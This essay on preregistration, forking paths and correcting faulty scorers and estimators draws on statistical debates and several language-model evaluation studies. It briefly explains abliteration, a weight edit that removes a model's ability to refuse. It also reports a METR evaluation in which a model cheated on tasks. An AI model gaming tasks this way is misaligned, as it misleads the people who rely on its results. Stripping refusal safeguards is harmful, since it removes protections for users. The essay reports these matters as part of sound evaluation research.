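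The argument supports the claim that the inflation is unknown better than it supports any particular size. The formula 1 − (1 − a)^k gives the chance of a false finding for a team that succeeds if any of its *k* tests passes. A researcher who chooses between Student's and Welch's tests by looking only at the variances runs one test per sample. If the variances carry no information about whether the test will pass, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate in the samples it is used on, the overall rate is still 5%. It rises towards the formula's figure only as the choice depends more on the result. Rubin is right, though, that a reader usually can't tell how strong that dependence was.

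Lakens takes the more practical view, as Rubin reports it, that other researchers can judge how much a deviation affects severity by examining the plausible alternative analyses. Rubin objects that the analyses plausible for the actual sample do not include those that a different sample would have called for.

A small calculation supports Lakens. Suppose a team claims support only if every reasonable estimator passes. With two estimators at the 5% level, both pass by chance in 0.25% of studies if they are independent and in about 2.5% if their correlation is 0.8. The rate can't exceed 5% for a list of any length, provided that one fixed, valid estimator would have been on the list whatever the data looked like. The team doesn't need to know *k*, but it misses more real effects and reaches no conclusion when the estimators disagree.

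Lakens and Rubin are arguing over severity, a concept that comes from Mayo. In her August 2026 post, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, she endorses Lakens's reason for preregistering and does not address Rubin's objection. She writes that in a properly designed significance test, the severity with which one may infer an effect is 1 minus the p-value, so a p-value of 0.03 gives a severity of 0.97. If the team reached 0.03 by searching through analyses, the reported p-value stays the same, but the chance of getting such a result when there is no effect is higher than 0.03, and severity is lower than 0.97.

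Searching does not always raise the chance of a false finding, as Mayo's example of the dented car illustrates. Even if a team reads hundreds of lines of code because it dislikes its result, a correct line will hardly ever fail a test on inputs with known answers.

Mayo also writes that she objects to dredging through data mainly because the method has done a poor job of telling a genuine effect from a spurious one in the case at hand, rather than because of how it performs over long runs of studies. A reader can often judge this without a number. But Rubin quotes a harsher line from one of her books, in which a severity that no one can calculate is "low because we don't have a clue how to compute it". These positions are in tension, and the post does not settle how a reader should rate a well-explained deviation whose error rate is unknown.

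Statisticians who accept the likelihood principle, as many Bayesians do, would reject the terms of this debate because they hold that the evidence in a dataset does not depend on what the researchers planned or would otherwise have done. Mayo replies that the chance of wrongly reaching an assessment of the evidence can grow even when the assessment stays the same. A team that reports a Bayes factor, a ratio comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data, can therefore still change its threshold to fit its result.

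### Claiming only what one path shows

In *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020), Rubin explains that a researcher can tie a p-value to the analysis actually followed and ignore those that other samples might have called for. He calls this conditional inference. The researcher who ran Welch's test then makes a claim about that test alone, and its error rate is the nominal 5%. To make a claim that covers both paths, the researcher should run each test at half the usual significance level.

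Mayo's related principle ties error rates to the experiment that was actually run, but Rubin thinks it fails on her own terms. A researcher who has abandoned a plan because of a surprise has to expect that repeating the new procedure would bring surprises too. Fixing the new procedure permanently would make it invalid for some samples and contradict the reason for abandoning the old plan, but leaving it open to change would make the error rate unknown again.

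Conditional inference is coherent, but it addresses a narrower question than most readers have. The hypothetical team that lowered its threshold to 4 points could correctly say that a fixed 4-point rule passes 2.3% of studies with no effect. But if the team would also have accepted 3 points or 1, it never followed that rule. Readers who want to know how often teams like this one report effects that don't exist need the unconditional rate.

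Rubin also questions whether severity should depend on a team's habits. In the approach he draws from Karl Popper, a test is severe to the extent that adding the hypothesis to background knowledge makes the evidence more probable. The researcher's private reasons for choosing the analysis do not affect severity, because other scientists can criticise the published test on its merits. Background knowledge includes the assumption that the instruments work, so a broken scorer matters under this approach too.

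### A coding error and a choice of estimator

When a change fixes a demonstrable coding error, the disagreement is much smaller than it first appears. Rubin's argument concerns responses to surprises in particular samples. The invented script would have miscounted "partly agrees" in every sample, and the registered text permits only one repair, so repeating the study adds no new tests to the procedure. For Lakens, there are no rival repairs to inspect. For Mayo, the planted labels show the error with almost no risk of a false alarm. Someone who reasons conditionally can make the claim the study set out to test, which is about the registered quantity.

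The remaining risk is that a better result would have left the error undiscovered. Even a single repair therefore creates a fork in the analysis, because some repetitions of the study would use the faulty script and others the repaired one. If neither version is biased when there is no effect, each passes 0.6% of null studies, so a team that can use both passes at most 1.2%. A faulty version biased towards the hypothesis produces far more false findings, as the 334 in the table show. A team can check for this bias by testing which way its error pushes the result when both conditions contain the same mix of answers.

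Rubin, Lakens and Mayo would respond differently to a choice between reasonable estimators. Suppose the judge in the invented example could not recognise partial agreement, and the team replaced it with one of four other judges. Rubin would say that the error rate is now unknown, or that the team should confine its claim to the judge it used. Lakens would want results from all four. Mayo would want to know whether the team picked the judge because it matched human labels or because it gave a larger effect. Publishing all four results is the most useful of these responses, because readers can check the results without relying on anyone's account of their motives. It can't correct the error rate if the team would have compiled a different list of judges after a different result.

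### Restoring a known error rate

A team can choose the repair in a way that the result can't influence, or test the repaired procedure on data it didn't use for the repair. Either is better than arguing about the team's motives.

A team can have the scorer repaired blind. Someone who has not seen the main result receives the stored answers in pairs, one pair per question, without labels showing which answer came with the expert line. That person decides how to repair the scorer and freezes the new version before the team restores the labels. If the expert line has no effect, either answer in a pair is equally likely to have come with it, and the unlabelled pairs give no information about which one did. A 5% test based on randomly swapping the labels therefore keeps its 5% false-positive rate, however much the person changed the scorer.

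Computing kappa doesn't require condition labels either, so the hypothetical team could have found and fixed its script error before anyone computed the 4-point difference. Checking kappa first in every study also prevents the result from influencing how hard researchers look for faults.

Blinding fails if the reviewer can work out the condition or the study's results. A model's answer may reveal the condition through a phrase such as "as an expert, you will know", and a colleague who knows that the study fell short may let it show. The team should remove telltale phrases where it can and choose a reviewer who has had no access to the results.

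A plan can include fallback rules, such as using a second judge if the first fails its validity check and reporting the study as uninterpretable if both fail. Rubin accepts that preregistration lets researchers document forking paths ahead of time. If the fallback gives researchers a second chance to find support for the hypothesis, the plan should divide the error rate between the two tests. Testing each at 2.5% gives a total false-positive rate of 4.9% if the tests are independent and about 3.9% if their correlation is 0.8.

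No list anticipates every fault, which is Rubin's main complaint. A plan can end its list with a rule that any unlisted fault makes the verdict uninterpretable until the team has new data. The number of possible analysis paths is then known. This rule wastes some studies, but in language-model research the loss is often small.

Suppose the team freezes the repaired procedure, then runs it on new outputs and keeps the registered threshold. In the invented study, the false-positive rate returns to 0.6% regardless of how the team arrived at the repair, assuming the standard error is still 2 points. This rate holds only if the new result replaces the old one. If the team claims support whenever either dataset passes, the rate is 1.2%. If it keeps collecting new datasets until one passes, up to a limit of five, the rate is 3.1%.

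The new data should include new questions. Some of the chance variation in the original result came from which 400 questions the team wrote, and reusing those questions would carry the same variation into the new result. The models may also give mostly the same answers. When Young and Matthews compared responses to an identical prompt under different random seeds, with race and sex stated, the four models in their first study changed their decision about strong opioids in only 3% to 18% of pairs.

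A hosted model may also have been changed by its provider since the original run, as Facchini found. Even the same weights can behave differently when the setup around them changes. Young and Matthews ran one model, Gemma 3 12B, as a compressed copy on their own machine and as a fuller-precision copy through a provider. On the larger set of cases, the provider's copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often with race and sex stated, although its pain ratings hardly changed. The two copies also differed in prompt format and serving software, so Young and Matthews do not attribute the gap to any single difference.

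If the invented team's new run passes, it supports the hypothesis for the model as the provider now serves it. If it fails, the original 7-point effect may have been due to chance, or the model may have changed. To help tell which, the team can resend a random sample of the old prompts alongside the new questions and score both with the repaired script. A clear drop in the effect on the old prompts would point to a changed model. If the team had saved the model's weights and ran them with the same software, it could rule out a changed model.

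## Corrections to scorers and estimators

A scorer fails when it gives an answer the wrong label or number. An estimator can fail even when every label is right, for example by counting repeated runs as independent evidence. Preregistration fixes both procedures in advance but does not test them, so a registered plan can contain either error.

Some scoring faults begin as parsing errors. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared several ways of using AI models to review code. The models' providers cut off users who exceed a quota, so Kwon's software searched each run's records for signs of a cut-off, including 429, the standard error code for too many requests. It found those digits inside 4294967295, a number in a reviewer's description of a defect, and it matched "Rate limit exceeded" in the code under review. It also missed real cut-offs because the providers used wording Kwon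 had not listed. In one part of the study, the software recorded all 24 pairs of runs as complete, although only two pairs had output from every model the plan required. Kwon now recommends checking that each required model produced output, because a list of error messages will always have gaps.

### Reversed scales and a plan that contradicts itself

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether language models are lenient toward the companies that made them. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models made by those companies. Each prompt followed one of 25 templates, such as a request for a summary or a question about whether to boycott the company. Judge models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and Finke and Casper averaged the three ratings. A high average was meant to indicate kind treatment of the company.

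The estimator is a regression that accounts for differences between models, stories, judges and templates. It estimates how much more favourable a company's models are when the story is about that company, where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the maximum. A permutation test, which shuffles the unexplained part of the scores many times, gives a p-value for each company.

Each of the 25 templates had its own content rubric, and two of the rubrics were backwards in the registered code. One template asked how regulators should respond to the story, and the other asked how suppliers should. Both rubrics gave a 1 to the mildest response and a 5 to the harshest, so the answers worst for the company got the highest scores. Finke and Casper reversed the scale for these two templates in every analysis. They do not report when they noticed the error.

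Anyone who compares the 25 rubrics can see this defect without knowing the results. The correct direction follows from the registered hypothesis, which is about how positively models discuss a company. Only the content rubrics varied by template. The rubrics for language and completeness were the same throughout and already ran in the right direction, so the correct repair reverses only the content rating. Finke and Casper write that they reversed the scale "for responses with these two templates", which could also mean that they reversed the average of all three ratings. Their published code should show which they did.

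The study reports no results without the reversal, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. The 25 templates and three ratings make 75 combinations, of which two were backwards. If favouritism is equally strong in all 75 and the true estimate is 0.148, the published figure for xAI, then leaving the error in place would give 0.140, and reversing the whole three-rating average for the affected templates would give 0.132. Neither would threaten the finding that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers. Even the smallest of the four estimates, 0.036 for OpenAI, has a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.048. The study found no evidence of favouritism for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

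The registered script also assumed a maximum rating of 10, while the registered text gave the correct maximum of 5. This error changed the units of the estimates but not the p-values, because the estimates from the shuffled data shrank by the same factor as the real one. Finke and Casper rescaled the estimates to match the text.

Finke and Casper's last problem was that their registration did not settle whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. It gave an equation for a two-sided test but described a one-sided test in words, and the code ran a one-sided test by default. They reported two-sided results throughout, reasoning that these are more conservative. That is true for a company whose models seem to favour it, but not for Google, whose estimate was slightly negative. After correction for seven comparisons, Google's p-value is 0.34 with a two-sided test and 1 with a one-sided test,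 because a one-sided test for favouritism can't detect unusual harshness. No result crosses 0.05 under either test, so reporting both resolves the contradiction. The paper's methods section still describes the p-values as one-sided, but Google's uncorrected value of 0.11 shows that they are two-sided, because a one-sided test would have given a value above 0.9.

The registered text also omitted the number of shuffles. The code defaulted to 2,000, but the authors ran a million. With 2,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005, or 0.0035 after correction, so the same four companies would have passed. The headline figure of p < 0.00001 would not have been possible with the default.

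### When judges disagree about the rubric

A disputed rubric seldom has an obvious fix, unlike a reversed scale. Gringras's two judges were Claude Opus 4.6, which used a checklist of critical actions, and Gemini 3 Flash, which used the rubric that capped the omission score. Under both judges' scores, patients got less information than doctors on average, but the models responsible for the gap differed between the two sets of scores.

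| Scorer | Gap for Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap for Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with checklist | +0.65 | +0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with capped rubric | +0.06 | +0.83 |

Opus was scoring its own answers in the first row. Switching judges while keeping the capped rubric also changed the result. The average gap was +0.22 with Gemini 3 Flash, and on smaller samples it was +0.16 with Gemini 3 Pro, +0.07 with GPT-5.2 and +0.30 with Opus. Google's judges gave the lowest omission scores and Anthropic's the highest. Planted answers can't easily settle a disagreement like this, because the judges rate the seriousness of omissions differently, and people may too.

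Gringras's registration required a test of the checklist, the study's main scorer. If physicians' agreement with the checklist scores fell below a kappa of 0.60, the checklist instructions were to be revised. Gringras never ran this test. The two physicians instead scored 100 answers with the capped rubric, and only seven of those answers also had checklist scores. On those seven, the checklist average was 1.43 and the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. The difference may come from the rubrics, so it doesn't prove the checklist wrong.

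Another concern is that a scorer may be tailored to known results. Kwon used keywords to decide whether a review had found a planted defect, and adjusted them until they reproduced the counts already recorded for two of the review methods. To test whether this had biased the scorer, Kwon compared the defective files with clean copies, wrote new keywords from the differences alone and rescored 72 runs, and no scores changed. However, one of the eight files had no clean copy, and Kwon knew the original results when writing the new keywords.

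### What to do with an empty answer

Gringras's first hypothesis, H1, was that every model leaves out a meaningful amount of information. The registered plan was to test whether each of six models had a median omission score above 0.5, using a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the scores by their distance from 0.5 and compares the ranks on either side. The plan specified averaging the answers to each scenario first and excluding empty outputs. The actual analysis used individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4, the worst possible.

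All six models passed the test as run, and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.00003. Under the registered rules, GPT-5.2 fails with a p-value of 0.08 and the other five pass. Gringras lists H1 as supported and discloses the registered result in a note.

This comparison changes two things at once, but Gringras published scores and summary figures detailed enough to separate the two changes. The table gives the p-value for GPT-5.2 under each combination.

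| | Empty outputs scored 4 | Empty outputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.00003 (as run) | 0.047 |
| Scenario averages | 0.0006 | 0.08 (as registered) |

The figures of 0.047 and 0.0006 were recalculated with a normal approximation, which also reproduces both published values. Either change alone would have brought GPT-5.2's p-value below 0.05, and only the registered combination fails to do so. The Holm correction for testing six models doesn't alter this, because it leaves the largest p-value unchanged when the others pass.

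Scoring an empty answer as 4 is reasonable because the user receives nothing, and 4 is the rubric's score for a complete refusal to engage. A model also should not get a better score by returning nothing on hard questions. Excluding the empty outputs lowers GPT-5.2's average omission score from 1.13 to 0.64, which would make it the best of the six models, ahead of Opus at 0.79.

The argument for excluding the empty outputs is that the study's settings may have caused them. GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty outputs in the main run of 600, and 85 of them had used all 2,048 tokens allowed. Gringras did not record the provider's reason for stopping, so the model may have run out of tokens before writing anything visible, or a content filter may have removed the answer. When doctors asked about insulin rationing, nine of ten answers were blank and the tenth was clinically excellent. If the token limit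 caused the blanks, a score of 4 measures the limit more than the model's willingness to share information.

Excluding the blanks also introduces bias, because they were not spread evenly. They made up 73 of 220 answers to doctors in the matched scenarios and none of the 220 answers to patients. The remaining answers to doctors therefore represent some scenarios poorly and others not at all. The best fix would be to rerun the prompts that got blank answers, using a larger allowance, and report how often the model still returns nothing.

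The score of 4 is still not a correction, because the registration anticipated empty outputs and gave a rule for them, and nobody has shown that the rule failed to measure what it was meant to measure. Scoring empty outputs as 4 measures something different, namely what users would have received under these settings. Gringras also didn't apply this score consistently. The tests of the gap between patients and doctors across models leave out GPT-5.2, as registered, and the comparison of the two scorers drops the empty outputs. Scoring them as 4 favors H1, but it would give GPT-5.2 a gap in the opposite direction to the one Gringras predicted. The verdict on H1 should be five of six.

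Even the 0.08 comes from an analysis that departs from the preregistered plan. Gringras had planned to score every answer in the main run with the checklist and to exclude all pilot data, but the analysis used 785 checklist scores, 540 of them from a pilot.

Kwon got the same kind of empty response and could diagnose the cause. A model was judging whether the conditions that would prove a reviewer's claim wrong could be checked within the file. It returned an empty response with no error message for two of 17 batches. The log recorded that the model had stopped at its length limit, and all its text was in a separate reasoning field. With a larger limit, one of the failed batches produced 13 judgments. The share of conditions rated checkable was 100% before the repair and 85% after it. Kwon had registered a prediction of below 50%, which failed either way, but the 100% figure was an artefact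 of the missing batches.

Kwon's plan treated missing output in the opposite way to Gringras's. An external review tool produced no output in 7 of 24 runs, and a sealed appendix kept those runs in the total. The tool found the planted defect in 9 runs, so its detection rate was 9 of 24 under that rule, or 9 of 17 counting only the runs with output. Kwon reports both rates.

### Repeated runs are not independent

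Testing H1 on individual answers also overstated the amount of evidence. The test included five GPT-5.2 answers to each of eighteen scenarios, and answers to the same scenario tend to be alike. Five similar answers provide less evidence than answers to five different scenarios, but the test gave them equal weight.

Statisticians call this *clustering*, and they measure its cost with the *design effect*:

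design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of observations in each cluster. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is 0 if observations in a cluster are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

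Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran each review method three times on each file, making 24 runs per method. A single pass by the AI reviewers found the planted defect in 14 runs. Two passes found it in 18 runs when each reviewer saw the other's findings before the second pass, and in 22 when those findings were hidden. The external tool found it in nine. Kwon had registered the comparisons and first analysed them with Fisher's exact test, which treats all 24 runs as independent.

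Runs on the same file were far from independent. The single-pass method found the defect every time on three files and never on two others. The intraclass correlation (ICC), estimated from Kwon's table of results, is about 0.53 for that method and 0.50 for two passes with hidden findings. With three runs per file and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 24 runs gave about as much information as 12 independent runs.

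With 24 runs per method, the difference between 22 and 14 successes is 33 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 12.5 points, which puts the difference 2.7 standard errors above zero. A design effect of 2 doubles the variance and raises the standard error to 17.7 points, so the difference is then 1.9 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 0.06.

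This is a rough check, because every method reviewed the same eight files and the formula doesn't account for that pairing. Kwon's corrected analysis used a permutation test to compare methods file by file. The two-pass method with hidden findings beat the single pass on five files and tied it on three. If the methods were equally good, each of the five differences could as easily have gone the other way. All five would favor the same method in 2 of the 32 possible patterns, so the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

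| Comparison | Successes | Fisher's test | By file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes (findings shared) and one pass | 18 and 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Two passes (findings hidden) and one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes (findings shared) and external tool | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| Two passes (findings hidden) and two passes (shared) | 22 and 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

Two comparisons that Kwon could have published as significant no longer pass at the 5% level. The result is now inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the second pass does nothing. Only five files distinguished the hidden-findings method from the single pass, so the smallest p-value this test could have produced was 0.0625. More runs on the same eight files would not be enough. Kwon calculates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a method that does better on 30% to 60% of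 files and never does worse.

This correction is well supported. The dependence between runs follows from the study's design, so a reader can identify the fault without looking at the p-values. Several repairs were possible, but the ones Kwon tried lead to the same conclusion. A sign test, which counts only how many files each method won, gives 0.0625 and 0.070 for the two comparisons that had been significant. Even if the runs were independent, correcting for four comparisons would raise both original p-values to 0.068. Kwon calls the repair a post hoc change of method and reports the old and new values together. The comparisons of error rates, none of them close to significance, remain uncorrected because they need a different model.

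### When the estimator measures something else

Correcting for clustering left a more serious problem in Kwon's comparison, which was meant to show what a second pass adds. The methods received identical prompts for the first pass, but by the end of it the shared-findings method had succeeded in 15 runs and the hidden-findings method in 20. The hidden-findings method finished eight runs ahead of the single-pass method, but it was already six ahead before its second pass began.

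Comparing the stored files from before and after each run's second pass gave a better estimate. The second pass added three successes when reviewers shared their findings and two when they did not, and it lost none. All five gains were on one file. Kwon noticed that the stored files allowed this comparison only after designing and partly running a new experiment to make it.

Kwon also withdrew a claim, reported with a p-value below 0.001, that the external tool had better coverage. A different statistical test would not have fixed the comparison, because the two percentages measured different things. The figure for Kwon's own system was the share of claims that passed an internal verification stage (122 of 178), while the figure for the external tool was the share of claims on which the scorer could reach a decision (87 of 94).

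Another correction supported a registered prediction that had first appeared to fail. Kwon had predicted that a second pass would make a review take 1.5 to 2.0 times as long, and first reported a ratio of 2.2 to 2.4. That calculation added the median times of the two stages, but the median of a total is not generally the sum of the medians of its parts. It also left out about two minutes that each run spent on other steps, which made the second pass look like a larger share of the total. The software had logged the full time of every run, and those logs gave ratios between 1.60 and 2.04, depending on the method and the formula. Five of the six ratios fell within the predicted range. Kwon published all six to avoid selecting among them. The correction favours the prediction, but the error in the first calculation is as easy to demonstrate as the clustering that removed the main result.

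### An undefined word and a lost version

Some changes in Kwon's study can't count as corrections, because the plan gave no clear rule to restore. Kwon expected a second pass to help because the reviewers could see each other's findings. Under the sealed plan, the method with shared findings had to beat the one with hidden findings to support this explanation. If the two were "similar", Kwon would attribute the benefit to having two attempts.

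The methods succeeded in 18 and 22 runs. The plan did not define "similar", which Kwon took to mean "not statistically distinguishable", and Kwon disclosed choosing this definition after seeing the data. The definition is generous in a small study because, even if the runs had been independent, the design had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 30 percentage points or more. The observed difference was 17 points. Under a stricter definition, such as a difference of no more than two runs, the result would have matched neither outcome in the plan.

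Kwon's decision to retract the explanation is still justified despite this problem. The condition required sharing findings to produce a better result, but sharing produced a worse one, so the condition failed however "similar" is defined. The plan also allowed Kwon to conclude that two attempts were the cause. Kwon did not, and failing to find a difference between two methods would not have shown why either of them works.

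Kwon resealed the scoring rules for the external tool after scoring had begun, and only one version of them survives. That version contains a prediction that at least 2.7% of the tool's claims would be wrong, but the measured rate was 1.1%. Kwon argues that the failed prediction does not rule out changes made to fit the results, since a revision could have changed the scoring rules and left the prediction alone.

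### A biased bootstrap that changed no conclusion

Correcting an estimator can also leave every verdict unchanged. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* used language models to rewrite each bank complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. It tested whether automated systems offered different remedies depending on the style. One of its main measures compares how much the average decision varies between styles with how much it varies between complaints.

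The 36 averages would differ slightly by chance even if style had no effect, so the measure subtracts the variation expected from noise. If the noise for a single complaint has variance *s*², the noise in an average over *C* different complaints has variance *s*²/*C*.

The study registered a bootstrap for this measure. Each sample draws *C* complaints from the original *C*, and some complaints appear more than once. A repeated complaint brings the same noise each time, so its copies do not cancel out as different complaints would. If a complaint appears *w* times, the correct noise variance is

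*s*² × (sum of *w*²) / *C*²

If a sample drawn from three complaints includes the first twice, the second once and the third not at all, the sum of *w*² is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, so the noise variance is 5/9 of *s*², or 0.56*s*². The usual formula gives only 0.33*s*². In large samples the sum of *w*² averages about 2*C*, so the registered bootstrap subtracted about half the noise it should have. The remaining noise makes differences between styles look larger than they are.

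The paper reports intervals from the corrected formula and puts the registered intervals in an appendix. Its conclusions are the same with either set, which readers can confirm only because both are available. The fault in the registered formula can be shown algebraically, and simulated complaints with no style effect would also expose it. There is also little choice in how to correct the formula. Kwon's correction for clustering shares these features, but it overturned a result.

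The paper handles registered statistics differently when they turned out to be hard to interpret. One was supposed to measure how arbitrary the decisions were, but it also picked up real differences in how style affected particular complaints, so the paper reports it as registered without treating it as a measure of arbitrariness alone. Another could miss a consistent effect of style if the two models that rewrote the complaints differed from each other, so the paper adds an analysis that divides the variation among its possible sources. In one system's output, this analysis attributes 1.6% of the variation within complaints to style effects that appeared with both rewriting models.

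Readers can tell these additions from the registered tests because the paper defines a label for each type of claim:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Confirmatory: registered and tested once on data held back for the purpose |
| S | Secondary, but also registered |
| PH | Post hoc |
| E | Exploratory |

The paper labels the added analysis PH, along with its limits for calling a difference negligible, such as a gap of less than one percentage point in how often complainants receive money. The author chose these limits after seeing the confirmatory results, in which every gap in that rate was within half a point. The paper therefore uses them to describe the size of the differences and does not claim that smaller differences are unimportant.

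### Time horizons outside preregistration

Even without a preregistered verdict to overturn, a correction can change a number that many people rely on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the chance of success is 50%.

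*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that a fix METR made to this modelling in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals between five and six weeks of progress.

Scoring made a far larger difference in June 2026, when METR published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure lowers a time horizon, counting it as success raises it, and leaving those runs out may remove the tasks on which cheating was easiest or most advantageous. As with GPT-5.2's empty answers, the right treatment depends on what the estimate is for. A run that reaches the required result by cheating is poor evidence that the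 model can do the task honestly, but good evidence of what the model may do when someone relies on it. Researchers can use a rule written before the runs to choose the main estimate, and publish the others to show how much the result depends on that rule.

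## Changed thresholds and rules with two readings

A threshold tests a hypothesis only if the result could have fallen below the threshold. The invented team lowered its threshold to the 4 points it had already measured, so the estimate could no longer fall short and the team learned nothing new from passing.

This holds even if the threshold was badly chosen. Suppose the team learns from other research that a rise of 3 points already matters in practice, so the registered threshold of 5 was too demanding. That is a good reason to register 3 points in the next study. But the team looked for a reason to lower the threshold because its estimate was 4, and if the estimate had been 2.5, the team might have found an argument for 2.

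The team can still report that agreement rose by 4 points, give the interval and explain why 3 points would matter. It can also freeze the new threshold and test it on new answers. The registered verdict for the existing answers remains "not supported", or "uninterpretable" if a validity check failed.

### A cut-off that almost no answer reached

Abliteration removes a language model's tendency to refuse requests. It finds a direction associated with refusal in the model's internal activity, then alters the weights so the model can no longer express it. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration also changes decisions unrelated to refusal.

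The study used two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original version and in a version abliterated by the same developer. These four arms received the same prompt and analysts' briefs. In the role of an investment fund's research director, each arm predicted whether 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. It answered five times per share and week, for a total of 5,400 decisions. Every answer also included a confidence between 0 and 1 and a "confession", one sentence arguing against the model's own decision. Weekly share movements are close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between two versions of a model reflects their tendencies more than their skill.

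Fafuła predicted in the preregistration that abliterated models would predict rises more often, make fewer low-confidence decisions and express less doubt in their confessions. Both models did predict rises more often, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and Qwen by 7.4 (5.0 to 9.7).

For the prediction about confidence, the registration defined a low-confidence decision as one at 0.45 or below. At most 0.2% of decisions in any arm were that low. Neither version of Gemma made any, so Gemma could not have shown the predicted fall. Qwen's share fell by 0.15 percentage points, or about eight decisions in 5,400, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.06. Because that interval excludes zero, Fafuła could have claimed support from Qwen, but instead called the difference negligible and declared the prediction not confirmed. That verdict is right, but the result is only weak evidence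 that abliteration leaves low confidence unchanged, because the cut-off was too low to detect much.

Fafuła then explored a cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data. Low-confidence decisions rose from 16% in the original Gemma to 30% in the abliterated one, the opposite of the registered prediction. Qwen had almost no decisions below this cut-off either.

The cut-off defines which decisions count as low-confidence, so moving it replaces the registered estimand. The registered text gave no reason to choose 0.60, and 0.50, 0.55 or the average confidence would have been equally reasonable replacements. The choice matters because Gemma's average confidence fell by only 0.008. If 14% of its decisions had moved from 0.65 to 0.60 and nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen by 0.007. The jump from 16% to 30% could therefore come from a very small shift that happened to cross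 the new cut-off. Fafuła released all 21,600 decisions, so readers can try other cut-offs.

An unexpected reversal is an attractive finding, so the results could have influenced the choice of 0.60 even though they contradict the author's prediction. Fafuła's central claim is that the same procedure lowered Gemma's average confidence by 0.008 and raised Qwen's by 0.109. The intervals are narrow and far apart, so variation between weeks is unlikely to explain the difference. However, average confidence was not one of the three registered predictions, so the claim remains exploratory until a new study registers it.

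### A missing word list and a faulty template

Fafuła planned to test the prediction about doubt by counting words of doubt in the confessions. In the registration, Fafuła committed to freezing the word list in a named file before the run, but did not create the file in time and froze a list afterwards. The table shows how the number of listed words per 100 words of confession changed from the original model to the abliterated one.

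| Words counted | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Words for uncertainty, risk or doubt | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions, such as "although" | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Both together | +0.43 | −1.17 |

The registered prediction was a fall, but the scorer was not registered, which left the most important choice open. Gemma's results support this prediction if the list contains only words for uncertainty and contradict it if the list also includes concessions, and neither interval includes zero. Fafuła published the results for each list and reported the prediction as exploratory, although the hypothesis was registered.

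A fault in data collection also gave the two versions of Gemma different prompts. The abliterated version came with an older chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the text a model receives. This template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned line breaks into visible codes. Fafuła found the fault by checking the rendered prompts against the logged number of tokens, the units into which a model splits text, then discarded the run and collected that arm again with the original model's template.

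Discarding the run was a correction because the design required identical prompts, anyone could demonstrate the fault without looking at the share predictions, and the obvious repair was to send the right prompt. The missing word list left a gap in the plan, with no earlier version to restore. The 0.45 cut-off was precise and Fafuła applied it as written, so using 0.60 instead would have changed a working rule.

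Fafuła had registered a plan to study 20 large companies first and to add 40 medium-sized ones only if at least one prediction showed an effect. The faulty run was among the results that met this condition, so it had already influenced the decision to add companies. In the new data, the abliterated Gemma predicted rises for the large companies 14.3 points more often than the original, which met the condition more clearly than before. The repair therefore strengthened the evidence for a registered prediction, but this is no reason to doubt the repair, because the mismatch in prompts was a fault whichever way it moved the result. The released data cover only the four final arms, so readers can't measure how much the old template had changed Gemma's answers.

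Fafuła also replaced the registered unit of analysis. The plan was to reduce each set of five answers to a consensus before testing, but the reported analysis uses individual decisions and resamples whole weeks. Resampling weeks is the more cautious way to calculate uncertainty, because it allows for correlation among all the decisions in a week. The paper would be stronger if it also reported the registered analysis, which can be calculated from the released decisions.

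### An equivalence margin chosen late

Researchers who want to show that two conditions give the same result need an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they would ignore. They usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. Both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

A team that sets its margin after seeing the results can always make it fit by choosing a number just beyond the far end of its interval. The invented team's original rise of 4 points had a 90% interval from about 0.7 to 7.3. After seeing this, the team could set a threshold of 4 and report an effect, or set a margin of 7.5 and report that the expert line makes no meaningful difference.

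In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked language models questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether an asset's price will be higher in a month. The models could answer, search the web or decline. They answered more often when shown a professional-looking panel of market data. Aggarwal then replaced the panel's technical indicators with figures from another date, and in a later version everything except the asset's name. Twelve models answered 37.6% of the time with real panels, 38.3% with false indicators and 36.8% with wholly false panels. Aggarwal concluded that real and false panels had equivalent effects on how often the models answered, within a margin of 5 percentage points.

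| Comparison with real panels | Difference in points | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False indicators, 12 models | +0.7 | −2.1 to +3.1 | Yes |
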